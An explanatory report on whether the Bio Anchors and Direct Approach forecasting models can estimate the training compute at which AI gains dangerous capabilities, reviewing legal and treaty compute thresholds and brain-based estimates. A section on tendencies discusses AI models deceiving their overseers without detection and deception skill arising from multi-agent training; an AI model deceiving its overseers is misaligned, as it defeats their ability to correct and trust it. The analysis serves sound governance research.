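# Can biological-anchor and Direct Approach models estimate the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous?

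## Training compute, dangerous capabilities and the two models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. People use it as a rough sign of how capable a model will be, and therefore how much harm it could do. Legislators use it in laws to identify models that need scrutiny, and proposed treaties would ban training any model with more than a set amount of it. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) and the Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published at the research organisation Epoch AI in 2023, both estimate how much training compute transformative AI would need, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

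A legislator needs a narrower estimate, the training compute at which a model first becomes able to do a particular dangerous thing, such as carrying out a long cyberattack or helping a novice with a biological weapon. Whether the two forecasting models can provide it depends on what happens to each of their inputs when the target changes to one of these capabilities.

### What training compute measures

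A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, many millions of times. Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip performs them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the rate corresponds to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude.

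Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, according to a draft treaty from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Those sixteen chips would need about nineteen years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would take about twelve days if they never idled.

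The compute used in real training runs varies widely. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP, according to an outside estimate cited in Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). Aguirre puts AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, at a hundred-thousandth of that, or roughly 2×10^20. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3×10^24. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The compute used to train the most notable models grew four- to fivefold every year between 2010 and May 2024.

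There is no agreed standard for which operations count toward a model's training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning (later training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic data. Aguirre would go further and include the compute of any larger model whose output was used to train a smaller one in the smaller model's total. He also notes that measured hardware performance can vary by a factor of ten with numerical precision and chip design. A forecast in FLOP is therefore comparable to a legal limit in FLOP only if both count FLOP in the same way.

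### Thresholds in law and in proposed treaties

A compute threshold is either a trigger, which imposes duties such as reporting or testing on anyone who trains a model with more compute than the threshold, or a cap, which forbids training such a model.

One argument for either model is that a developer can estimate an AI system's training compute in advance but can't test its abilities until it has been trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they fall back on compute because no one can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do. Researchers have also fitted curves, known as scaling laws, which show a system's prediction error falling smoothly as training compute rises. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that an inspector can verify the compute afterwards, and that a high threshold wouldn't affect small companies and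 university laboratories because large runs cost millions of dollars.

The same article recommends treating a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, together with some procedure for updating it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise describes thresholds as an initial filter. That advice suits a trigger, since a trigger set too low costs some unnecessary paperwork. A cap leaves less room for error. If it is too low it bans harmless models, and if it is too high it permits the model that it exists to prevent. The principal figures are these:

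| Source | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, with extra duties for the developer |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | Reporting to the government |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 FLOP | Reporting to the government |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
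| Scher and colleagues, for further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | Registration and reporting |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Ban |

The bans in the table run from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes all three legal thresholds. Neither law includes a calculation that leads from a harm to an amount of compute. The US order, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, did set the threshold for biological-sequence models a thousand times lower than the general one. That makes sense if specialised skill takes less compute than general skill, as AlphaFold suggests. But AlphaFold would have fallen more than two orders of magnitude below even the lower threshold. Under the European law, the Commission may classify a model as a systemic risk on other criteria even when its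 compute is below the threshold.

The European threshold dates from 2023, and in April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex. The rules were due to become enforceable that August. The Commission can change the number by itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. France and Germany have pushed for a higher number to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way to rebut the presumption. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the Commission's research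 arm then published six reports on regulating general-purpose models, which covered compute thresholds among other subjects. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April the Commission had still not committed to an update. The reported reasons for raising the threshold are the burden on firms and the pace of the technology, neither of which shows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

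Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and they describe many of the numbers in their draft as best guesses that need further study. They choose conservative limits because of this uncertainty and because a cap set too high could do enormous harm. Their ban at 10^24 FLOP falls slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. They expect models of that size to be safe with the algorithms available then, and they want a margin for better algorithms later. They set a lower limit on further training because many models above 10^24 already exist, some with parameters that anyone can download. A treaty could no longer stop people using those models, but it might stop people improving them substantially. They chose the 10^22 threshold partly for administrative reasons, since a hobbyist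 would not cross it by accident, and partly because models of that size have so far appeared innocuous.

The draft treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence rather than narrower harms. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A compute cap well below the level needed for superintelligence might still permit a model that gives real help to a cybercriminal. The authors regard protection against misuse as a side benefit and do not estimate how much training compute would make misuse possible.

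Aguirre, a physicist, expanded his essay in 2025 under the title *Keep the Future Human*. It proposes capping training compute at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a finished model may run at 10^20 FLOP/s. He says he chose the training cap because it exceeded the compute of every system then in existence, and he allows that a larger or smaller number might prove right as people learn how capability scales with compute. Scher and colleagues also start from the size of existing models, but his cap is a thousand times higher than theirs. Much of the difference comes from his purpose, which is to set a hard backstop against runaway superintelligence and leave less extreme dangers to liability law and safety regulation. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause acute harm unless the limit is quite low.

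How low a compute limit can be set depends on how well it can be enforced. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, only some of which specify a compute threshold, and asked when each enforcement method would fail as violations required less compute. They conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring declared facilities hold up fairly well, but finding hidden facilities becomes intractable. Satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A thousand H100s at full speed could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four months, so a hidden site too small for satellites to detect reliably could exceed it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sketches a "Compute Pause Button", a mix of licences, export controls and controls on chips that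 would block training runs beyond a critical threshold. Such a system would need someone to set the threshold. If dangerous capabilities arrive at 10^27 FLOP, enforcement could focus on a few very large sites, but at 10^23 it would have to cover installations that fit in an ordinary building.

### Onset compute

This report uses "onset compute" to mean the smallest amount of training compute at which a model has a particular capability, for a given set of algorithms and a given effort to draw that capability out.

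Arithmetic is a harmless example of such a measurement. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its 2020 language model, the smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that scores rose well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP and continued to improve with scale. On that test, with those methods, 2×10^22 is a reasonable figure for the onset of arithmetic. Some researchers dispute that anything sudden happens at such points and attribute the jump to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. The article argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, because a nearly right sum is still wrong. Both sides can be correct, since the underlying skill may grow smoothly while the onset marks the point where it crosses a chosen threshold. The estimate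 then depends on how one specifies a dangerous capability.

Algorithms belong in the definition because they change how much compute a given capability needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls threefold each year. If that trend continues, a capability with an onset of 10^26 FLOP today would have an onset of about 10^25 FLOP in two years and about 10^24 in four. An onset estimate without a date can therefore become misleading within a few years.

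Effort belongs there because developers can make a model more capable after training. They fine-tune it, teach it to use tools such as a web browser, and write software that breaks a large task into steps for it. These additions usually use far less compute than the original training, and they can greatly improve the model's performance. Letting the model work for longer on each question can do the same. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a well-known test of abstract reasoning. The upper figure equals the total training compute at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring. A model that fails a dangerous task when a tester asks it once may succeed with better tools and a thousand attempts, so the two tests would give different onset compute for the same set of models.

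Nobody can measure the training compute at which a capability first appears until a model has that capability. Before that, an estimate should be a probability distribution over many possible FLOP values.

### Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach

Bio Anchors treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimates how much computation went into producing one. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of Cotra's draft report lists the inputs: the number of operations a brain performs per second, the time a person takes to mature, the computation done by animals with neurons over evolutionary history, the information in the genome, and the amount of experience that makes up one training example for a skill. Cotra combines these into six hypotheses about the training compute needed for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Their medians range from about 10^28 FLOP, based on the lifetime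 of one brain, to about 10^41 FLOP, based on all of evolution. She weights the hypotheses, reserves 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low, and combines them into a single distribution over FLOP. A separate part of the model forecasts when someone could afford that much compute, which turns the distribution into dates.

The Direct Approach uses scaling laws instead of biology. These laws describe how a language model's error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) falls as training compute rises. Barnett and Besiroglu convert that error into the amount of text a judge would have to read to reliably tell the model's writing from a human expert's. The user supplies the length of the task and a slowdown factor, which accounts for human judges needing more text than an ideal statistical judge would. The approach then estimates the training compute at which a model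 could produce work of that length that a judge could not distinguish from the expert's. Because the inputs are uncertain, the result is again a distribution over FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu were interested in transformative AI, so they considered long, demanding tasks such as writing a scientific paper.

Reusing or retargeting these models is attractive because both express their estimates in the unit that laws and draft treaties already use, and both attach probabilities. With a probability distribution for the training compute at which some cyber capability emerges, a treaty drafter could find the compute at which the chance of danger reaches 5% and set the cap there, for reasons others could inspect and dispute. That would be better than basing the cap on whatever models already exist.

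The proposals for caps reach their numbers in other ways. The closest they come to a retargeting is a footnote in the earlier edition of Aguirre's essay. Aguirre cites rough estimates that the brain's capacity is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and notes that 10^16 FLOP/s over thirty years comes to about 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. In the main text, he suggests that this amount may mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. His calculation resembles the one in Cotra's lifetime hypothesis, though her median after adjustments is about three orders of magnitude higher. But he presents the match as an interesting coincidence and gives a separate reason for his cap of 10^27 FLOP. The comparison also does not concern any specific danger. A brain spends thirty years learning to see, walk, talk and much else, and the total cannot be used to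 work out how much of it a person would need to break into a computer network.

Epoch AI's summary suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same anchors under somewhat different definitions of transformative AI, because the anchors affect the result much more than the precise definition does. This is convenient for forecasters, since disputes over the definition need not change the result, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the model to a different capability. If the definition hardly affects the answer, replacing "transformative" with "can carry out a long cyberattack" would return nearly the same distribution. The match would come from how the model is built and would not be evidence about cyberattacks. Estimating the compute needed for a different capability requires changing the inputs themselves.

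Forecasting and setting a compute cap also depend on opposite ends of the distribution. The summary describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date the method gives is a soft upper bound, and AI might well arrive sooner by a more efficient route. That bound is useful to someone asking how long the world has to prepare. But someone drafting a safe cap needs to know how little compute might suffice, and a method that errs on the high side would set the cap above the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

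## Defining the capability to be estimated

Both models start from a description of what the AI has to be able to do. In Bio Anchors, Cotra's description determines how large the network must be and how much training it needs. In the Direct Approach, the user describes the capability by choosing an expert and a length of text. Neither model has a separate input for capability, so anyone with a different target has to change these inputs instead.

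### What Cotra's transformative model has to do

In an interview with the podcaster Filan, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubled every two and a half years instead of roughly every twenty-five. She likes this definition because it avoids arguments over whether a machine has feelings or counts as generally intelligent. But nobody can calculate the training compute of a growth rate, so she substitutes a single trained network that would speed up growth that much if people ran many copies of it everywhere.

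Cotra pictures this network as roughly a "virtual human", able to do whatever a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thinks a virtual human would be sufficient but more than is strictly necessary, since a transformative model could have gaps in some areas and exceed people in others. To estimate the network's size, she starts from the computation of a human brain and divides it by about ten, because the model need not do everything a brain does. This is the only explicit adjustment for the target. She then multiplies by about a hundred, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, which gives a network about ten times the size of a brain.

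The target also affects the estimate because it determines what the model has to learn. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) describes two ways a model trained in 2020 could have doubled the economy by about 2024. It could automate so many jobs that large parts of the economy would move almost at once to the pace of faster-thinking AI workers. Or it could be an automated scientist that speeds up research into another technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, by much more than tenfold, and that technology would then raise growth.

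She argues that on either route, the model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. A model that could replace any worker would have to learn unfamiliar tasks on the job. An automated scientist would have to master ideas that its training data did not fully cover, with little help, because human researchers could not keep up with it.

Models trained in the ordinary way need far more experience than people do to learn a skill. Professional video game players train for a few years, while AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, played the equivalent of 400,000 years. GPT-3 read what would take a person about 3,000 years, and Cotra judged it much less useful than a human in almost every language-based job. She doubts that researchers will write a far better learning rule by hand, so she expects them to train models on the task of learning itself (meta-learning).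 A single training example might then last months or years of the model's experience, and long examples take a lot of compute. Her three hypotheses based on neural networks have medians from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long an example has to be.

Many dangerous capabilities may not require human-like learning. Cotra thinks models trained only on short examples could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, including customer service, telemarketing, personal assistance and routine coding. These jobs divide into short, fairly repetitive tasks, for which developers can collect examples or build a practice environment. The work involved in telephone fraud closely resembles telemarketing, so the low end of her compute range would suit it better than the high end.

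An intrusion into an unfamiliar computer network is harder to classify. Much of the work may be familiar, but the intruder also has to learn how the network is laid out and who uses it. Whether that counts as learning a new skill is a judgement call that could move the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra wrote her report, shows the same dependence in his summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*. He says the method estimates the cost of training a model as big as a human brain "to perform the hardest tasks humans do", such as learning science from textbooks as well as a person can, and advancing science by asking questions and writing papers. He allows that a smaller model might be enough. The case for a brain-sized network rests on the difficulty of those tasks, so it weakens for any harm that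 an ordinary person could cause with some training.

### Dangerous capabilities and the human worker

Developers have written their own definitions of dangerous capabilities, and the wording determines what kind of quantity has to be estimated. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process without human intervention. In cybersecurity, High includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

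A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology either by helping an expert or by working without people, and it might gain one of these abilities well before the other. The level's onset compute is the lower of the amounts needed for the two abilities, so an estimate based only on the autonomous one could be too high.

#### Work that an expert does alone

A long cyberattack and AI research are the closest matches to Cotra's virtual human. People do both mostly at a computer, and researchers can estimate how long a skilled person takes. The compute requirement can then be defined as the smallest training compute at which a model completes a task of a given length, with given tools, at a given success rate. AI research fits most easily because Cotra's automated scientist already does it.

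An attacker might accept a success rate of one in a hundred, which an employer would not, because failed attempts can be cheap and there are many targets. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Using a benchmark that records when the model succeeds half the time would therefore date the onset of danger later than the point at which the model becomes useful to an attacker. Defences have the opposite effect, since failed attempts may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. A definition based on employment leaves out both effects, so a cyber target has to specify the number of attempts and the quality of the defence as well as the length of the task.

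#### Uplift

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 and OpenAI's High level for biology all concern help given to a person. Uplift is the difference between how that person does with the AI model and without it, so it depends on both the person and the model. The compute requirement is the smallest amount of training compute at which a stated group of people improves by a stated amount over a stated alternative. A model of a virtual human has no counterpart to the group, the amount or the alternative.

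Suppose novices succeed at some task 2% of the time on their own and 10% of the time with a model, while experts go from 60% to 70%. The novices' success rate rises fivefold and the experts' by only a sixth, but the experts gain ten percentage points and the novices eight. Whether the model has crossed the threshold therefore depends on which people the threshold covers and whether improvement is measured as a ratio or a difference. It also depends on what the model is compared with. If novices already have last year's model, this year's may add little, even though the two together have made the world more dangerous. OpenAI deals with this by using the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline.

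The compute needed for uplift could be far lower than the compute needed to replace an expert, because a model can help with one part of a job and leave the rest to a person. Cotra's customer service example works this way, with a human ready to take over the call when necessary. It is also possible that no amount of training compute would be enough. For example, if a novice is held back by unsteady hands in the laboratory, a model that only gives written advice might never produce the required improvement. A probability distribution for uplift should therefore give some weight to this outcome. Cotra does something similar in Bio Anchors, where she reserves 10% for the chance that all her hypotheses are too low.

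#### Abilities that no human has

Nobody can reliably predict what a protein will do from its sequence, and a model that could might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Since there is no human worker to imitate and no human completion time to measure, the compute requirement has to be estimated by comparing models' predictions with laboratory measurements and finding the training compute at which they become accurate enough for a stated purpose.

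Bio Anchors bases its network size on the human brain, which has no bearing on this task. AlphaFold already predicts protein shapes, and its training took less than a billionth of the compute in the lowest of Cotra's three neural-network medians. A retargeted estimate could therefore miss badly if it kept her network size. This does not count against her own forecast, because she never claimed that every valuable ability needs a brain-sized network, and she told Filan that several specialised models might together transform the economy before a single general one could. The Direct Approach has a related gap, since no human expert's output could serve as the standard.

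#### Tendencies

Deception differs from the other targets because a model may be able to deceive but rarely do it. Developers care about how often a model misleads people, in what circumstances and to what end. How often it does so depends on what the training rewarded as well as the amount of training, so two models with the same training compute can behave very differently. More training might even make deception less frequent, if developers used it to teach honesty. There is therefore no reason to expect a single compute threshold above which models deceive.

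Cotra touches on the ability in her report when she describes how training on long examples might work. In one version, many copies of an agent compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years. She compares this to human evolution, in which slightly cleverer people could win more allies and deceive their enemies more easily. If she is right, such training could produce skill at deception as a by-product, but that skill would come from the kind of training rather than its size.

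An estimator can still estimate the compute at which a model becomes able to deceive a particular overseer without detection. Such deception is a task with a success rate, and it belongs with the work that a person can do alone. The estimate gives a lower bound on the compute at which a tendency to deceive could cause serious harm, because a model that cannot fool its overseers is a smaller danger even if it tries constantly. The estimate does not show whether a model above the bound will try.

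### Earlier changes of target

Forecasters have already changed the target capability in Bio Anchors several times, and each case shows which inputs changed. Cotra's 2020 report, for example, includes a short calculation for a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does. She multiplies the computation the network does per subjective second, the length of one training example in subjective seconds, and the number of examples. (A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a human processes in one second.) She estimates the number of examples as 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters.

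For the video game she assumes that one example lasts an hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She chooses a network larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3×10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. That gives about 6.5×10^10 examples and 2×10^25 FLOP in total, which she estimates would cost $200 million. (The printed formula uses 10^11 instead of the parameter count, which would give about 4×10^26 FLOP, but her total matches 3×10^9.) She thinks nobody had shown such a model by 2020 because the ability isn't worth that much.

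Most of the fall from her main estimates comes from the smaller network. With the same one-hour example but her transformative model, which has 3×10^14 parameters and uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the formula gives about 2×10^34 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude more. She chose the smaller size because people have seen mice learn complex behaviours, while the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous. No animal provides comparable evidence for breaking into computer networks or advising a novice in a laboratory. Anyone who applies the formula to these capabilities has to choose a size without such evidence, and that choice may matter more than everything else in the calculation.

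Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model sets separate training requirements for AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them, in order to estimate how quickly the world would move from the first to the second. He calls the difference between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap, where "effective" means that better algorithms count as extra compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that he set the requirement for the upper level, artificial general intelligence, by the same method as Bio Anchors. He added a model of how automating AI research would speed up progress towards that level.

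Using a gap of this kind to estimate the training compute for a dangerous capability is appealing, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the original estimate. One could assume that some cyber capability needs a certain number of orders of magnitude less compute than a transformative model, and shift Cotra's whole distribution down by that amount. Cotra told Filan that her estimate for a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and subtracting a fixed number from the exponent leaves that span unchanged. If the size of the gap is also uncertain, the span gets wider.

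Sliding the curve also requires an estimate of where the dangerous task falls in the order of automation. The share of work automated doesn't determine this, because twenty per cent of cognitive work could include most of what a criminal needs or consist largely of form-filling and customer calls. Davidson could leave the question open because he was interested in economic growth, which depends more on the value of the automated work than on which tasks are automated.

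In 2022 Cotra lowered the target of her forecast. She had assumed a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most machine learning research and engineering might be enough, because AI that accelerated AI research would soon lead to systems that could do the rest. This made her expect a smaller network. She also saw much less need for human-like learning, since a coding model could work close to the material it had trained on. She therefore gave more weight to short training examples.

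She kept the brain as the reference for size and still used scaling laws to estimate how much data a network of that size would need. She also gave significant weight to a new possibility, that simply scaling a language model to about the size of a brain would be enough.

She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later look back at the forecast, gives her revised date as 2040, compared with a headline prediction centred on the 2050s. The change of target was first on her list of reasons, but several others also moved the date earlier, so the lower bar explains only part of the shift. For example, she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, and she expected AI itself to speed up research.

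Cotra's reasons for thinking that AI research is easier to automate apply more to some dangerous capabilities than to others. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, and she argues that the code contains most of the reasoning that went into it. A biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind the result. If she is right, cyber capabilities would share much of the advantage she gives to AI research, but help with laboratory work would share little of it. Lowering both targets by the same amount would ignore this difference.

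More recent forecasts still target a narrow capability but no longer base their estimates on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, targets an Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group still expresses the requirement as effective compute, but bases it on time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

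The definition of an Automated Coder doesn't specify the time horizon it needs, so the forecasters have to judge that too. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his median estimate of the required time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months. At that pace, a threefold cut brings the requirement about six months closer, even though the capability being forecast had not changed. Time horizons could similarly measure progress toward long cyberattacks, provided someone decides how long an attack must be to count as dangerous. For uplift, the equivalent would be a series of trials in which people attempt a task with and without each new model.

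## The brain as a yardstick: size, lifetime and evolution

Cotra takes four quantities from biology: the computation a human brain does each second, the computation it does while a person grows up, the information in the human genome, and the computation that all animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. All four concern producing a whole human mind, so estimating the training compute at which a single dangerous skill appears would require working out what share of each quantity belongs to that skill, and in some cases there may be no such share.

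### How much computation a brain does

Cotra's figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who was her colleague at Open Philanthropy. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods.

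Carlsmith relies most on a count of the signals that pass between neurons, which he summarises in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, connected by 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called synapses. An average neuron probably sends an electrical pulse between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 pulses cross synapses every second. Modelling the effect of each crossing might take 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith expects the computation needed for learning to fit inside that range. He thinks the brain's other signals add little, because many of them are slower or less precise.

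His other methods scatter more widely:

| Method | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina, using the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up from the retina, using neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from image recognition in the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
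| Most that an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | About 7×10^21 |
| Comparing the brain's internal communication with that of computers | From 10^14 or less up to 3×10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 10^15 to 10^17, depending on what is counted. Counting only the pulses that cross synapses gives the low end, and including the processing inside each neuron's branches, or the slower chemical signals, raises the figure by orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches 8.6×10^16 to 1.7×10^18, largely because it uses neurons' maximum firing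 rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, while Carlsmith uses the average.

Even if neuroscientists agreed on how much computation the brain performs, the figure would show only that this much is enough to match it. Carlsmith compares his task to planning a brick bridge by studying the only bridge across the local river. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but fewer might do. Likewise, a compute budget big enough for every cognitive task a person can do is big enough for writing malicious software. An estimate for that one skill would need to establish how much smaller the budget could be, and the brain figure doesn't help with that.

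### From a brain to a number of parameters

Cotra's model runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second after her adjustments for scope and efficiency. She also estimates how many parameters it has, because larger networks need more training data. A typical network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra assumes that a model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. She bases this on the rate at which synapses fire (roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second), the speed at which people speak (about two and a half words a second) and read (about four), and the time they take to react to events (about a quarter of a second). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s per parameter, so the model would have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She expects developers to keep the number down to reduce the training data needed,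 and centres her distribution on 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

FLOP per parameter reflects how engineers build networks, so it carries over fairly well to a narrower target, with some exceptions. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters, and some recent networks use only a small part of their parameters on any one input.

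The assumption of a human pace applies less widely. It suits skills that consist of reading and writing, including much of programming and giving advice. But a model that processes protein sequences has no human reading speed to match, and a "subjective second" of its experience has no definite length. The choice of pace affects the result, because a model that handled inputs a hundred times faster on the same computing budget would have a hundred times fewer parameters and, by Cotra's rule for data, would need about forty times fewer training examples.

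### A fraction of the brain

One way to lower the brain-based estimate is to count only the part of the brain that a skill uses. In Cotra's calculation, a smaller network does less computation per second of experience and also needs less experience, so she estimates that a tenfold change in size changes training compute about a hundredfold. If a skill used 1% of the brain, her lowest neural-network median would fall from about 10^31 to about 10^27 FLOP. At 0.01%, it would fall to about 10^23. The range between these two guesses includes every cap that treaty drafters have proposed.

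Carlsmith's work on vision suggests how well anyone could choose the fraction. He worked in the opposite direction, from one skill to the whole brain. A neural network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to sort an image into one of a thousand categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match them. To scale this up, Carlsmith needed to know what share of the brain does the same job. He assumed that the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and guessed that 1% to 10% of its capacity is used for anything like sorting images. Including a more cautious assumption based on one region of the cortex, his estimates of the share run from 0.003% to 1% of the brain, and he calls the figures behind them "very made-up".

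That range spans two and a half orders of magnitude for one of the brain's best-studied abilities, and it widens to about five when expressed as training compute.

The approach can also be tested on image recognition, because the training compute for that skill is known. If the skill uses 0.03% of the brain, near the middle of Carlsmith's range, it needs 3×10^11 FLOP/s. Cotra's ratio then gives about 10^10 parameters, and her rule of 1,700 × P^0.8 examples gives 1.7×10^11 images. At a tenth of a subjective second per image, training would take about 5×10^21 FLOP, even without her tenfold allowance for clumsy human designs. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, took about 10^19, according to a figure Carlsmith cites, so the estimate is about 500 times too high. Part of the gap may be justified, because such networks still make mistakes that people don't, and Carlsmith allowed for a tenfold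 to thousandfold increase in computation to match a person fully.

Computer intrusion would be harder to estimate, because nobody has identified a part of the brain that does it, and the cortex may not divide up by task. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists have largely moved away from the idea that each region specialises in one task, and that even the visual cortex takes part in movement, prediction and learning. A hacker reads, plans, remembers and guesses what other people have done. Together, these activities could use most of the brain, so the fraction would be close to one and the estimate would be about the same as in Cotra's transformative model.

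### An animal's brain

Cotra sized her video-game model by what a mouse can learn, so she didn't have to divide up a brain. This is better evidence than a guessed fraction of a brain, because a whole mouse brain is known to be capable of that learning.

The method depends on finding an animal that has the skill. For skills that only humans have, the smallest brain known to manage them is a human one, so the estimate is again 10^15 FLOP/s. This can't be right in general, because no other animal can multiply ten-digit numbers, yet computers could do it in the 1950s with far less computing power. Evolution never produced these skills in a smaller brain, but that isn't evidence that they need a large one.

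### A lifetime, and a specialist's training

Cotra's lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^9 seconds, the roughly 32 years a person takes to reach peak productivity. The result is 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra doubts that a transformative model could come so cheaply, and she moves the median up by a further three orders of magnitude, to 10^27. (It rises to about 10^28 once she rules out amounts of compute that developers had already tried.)

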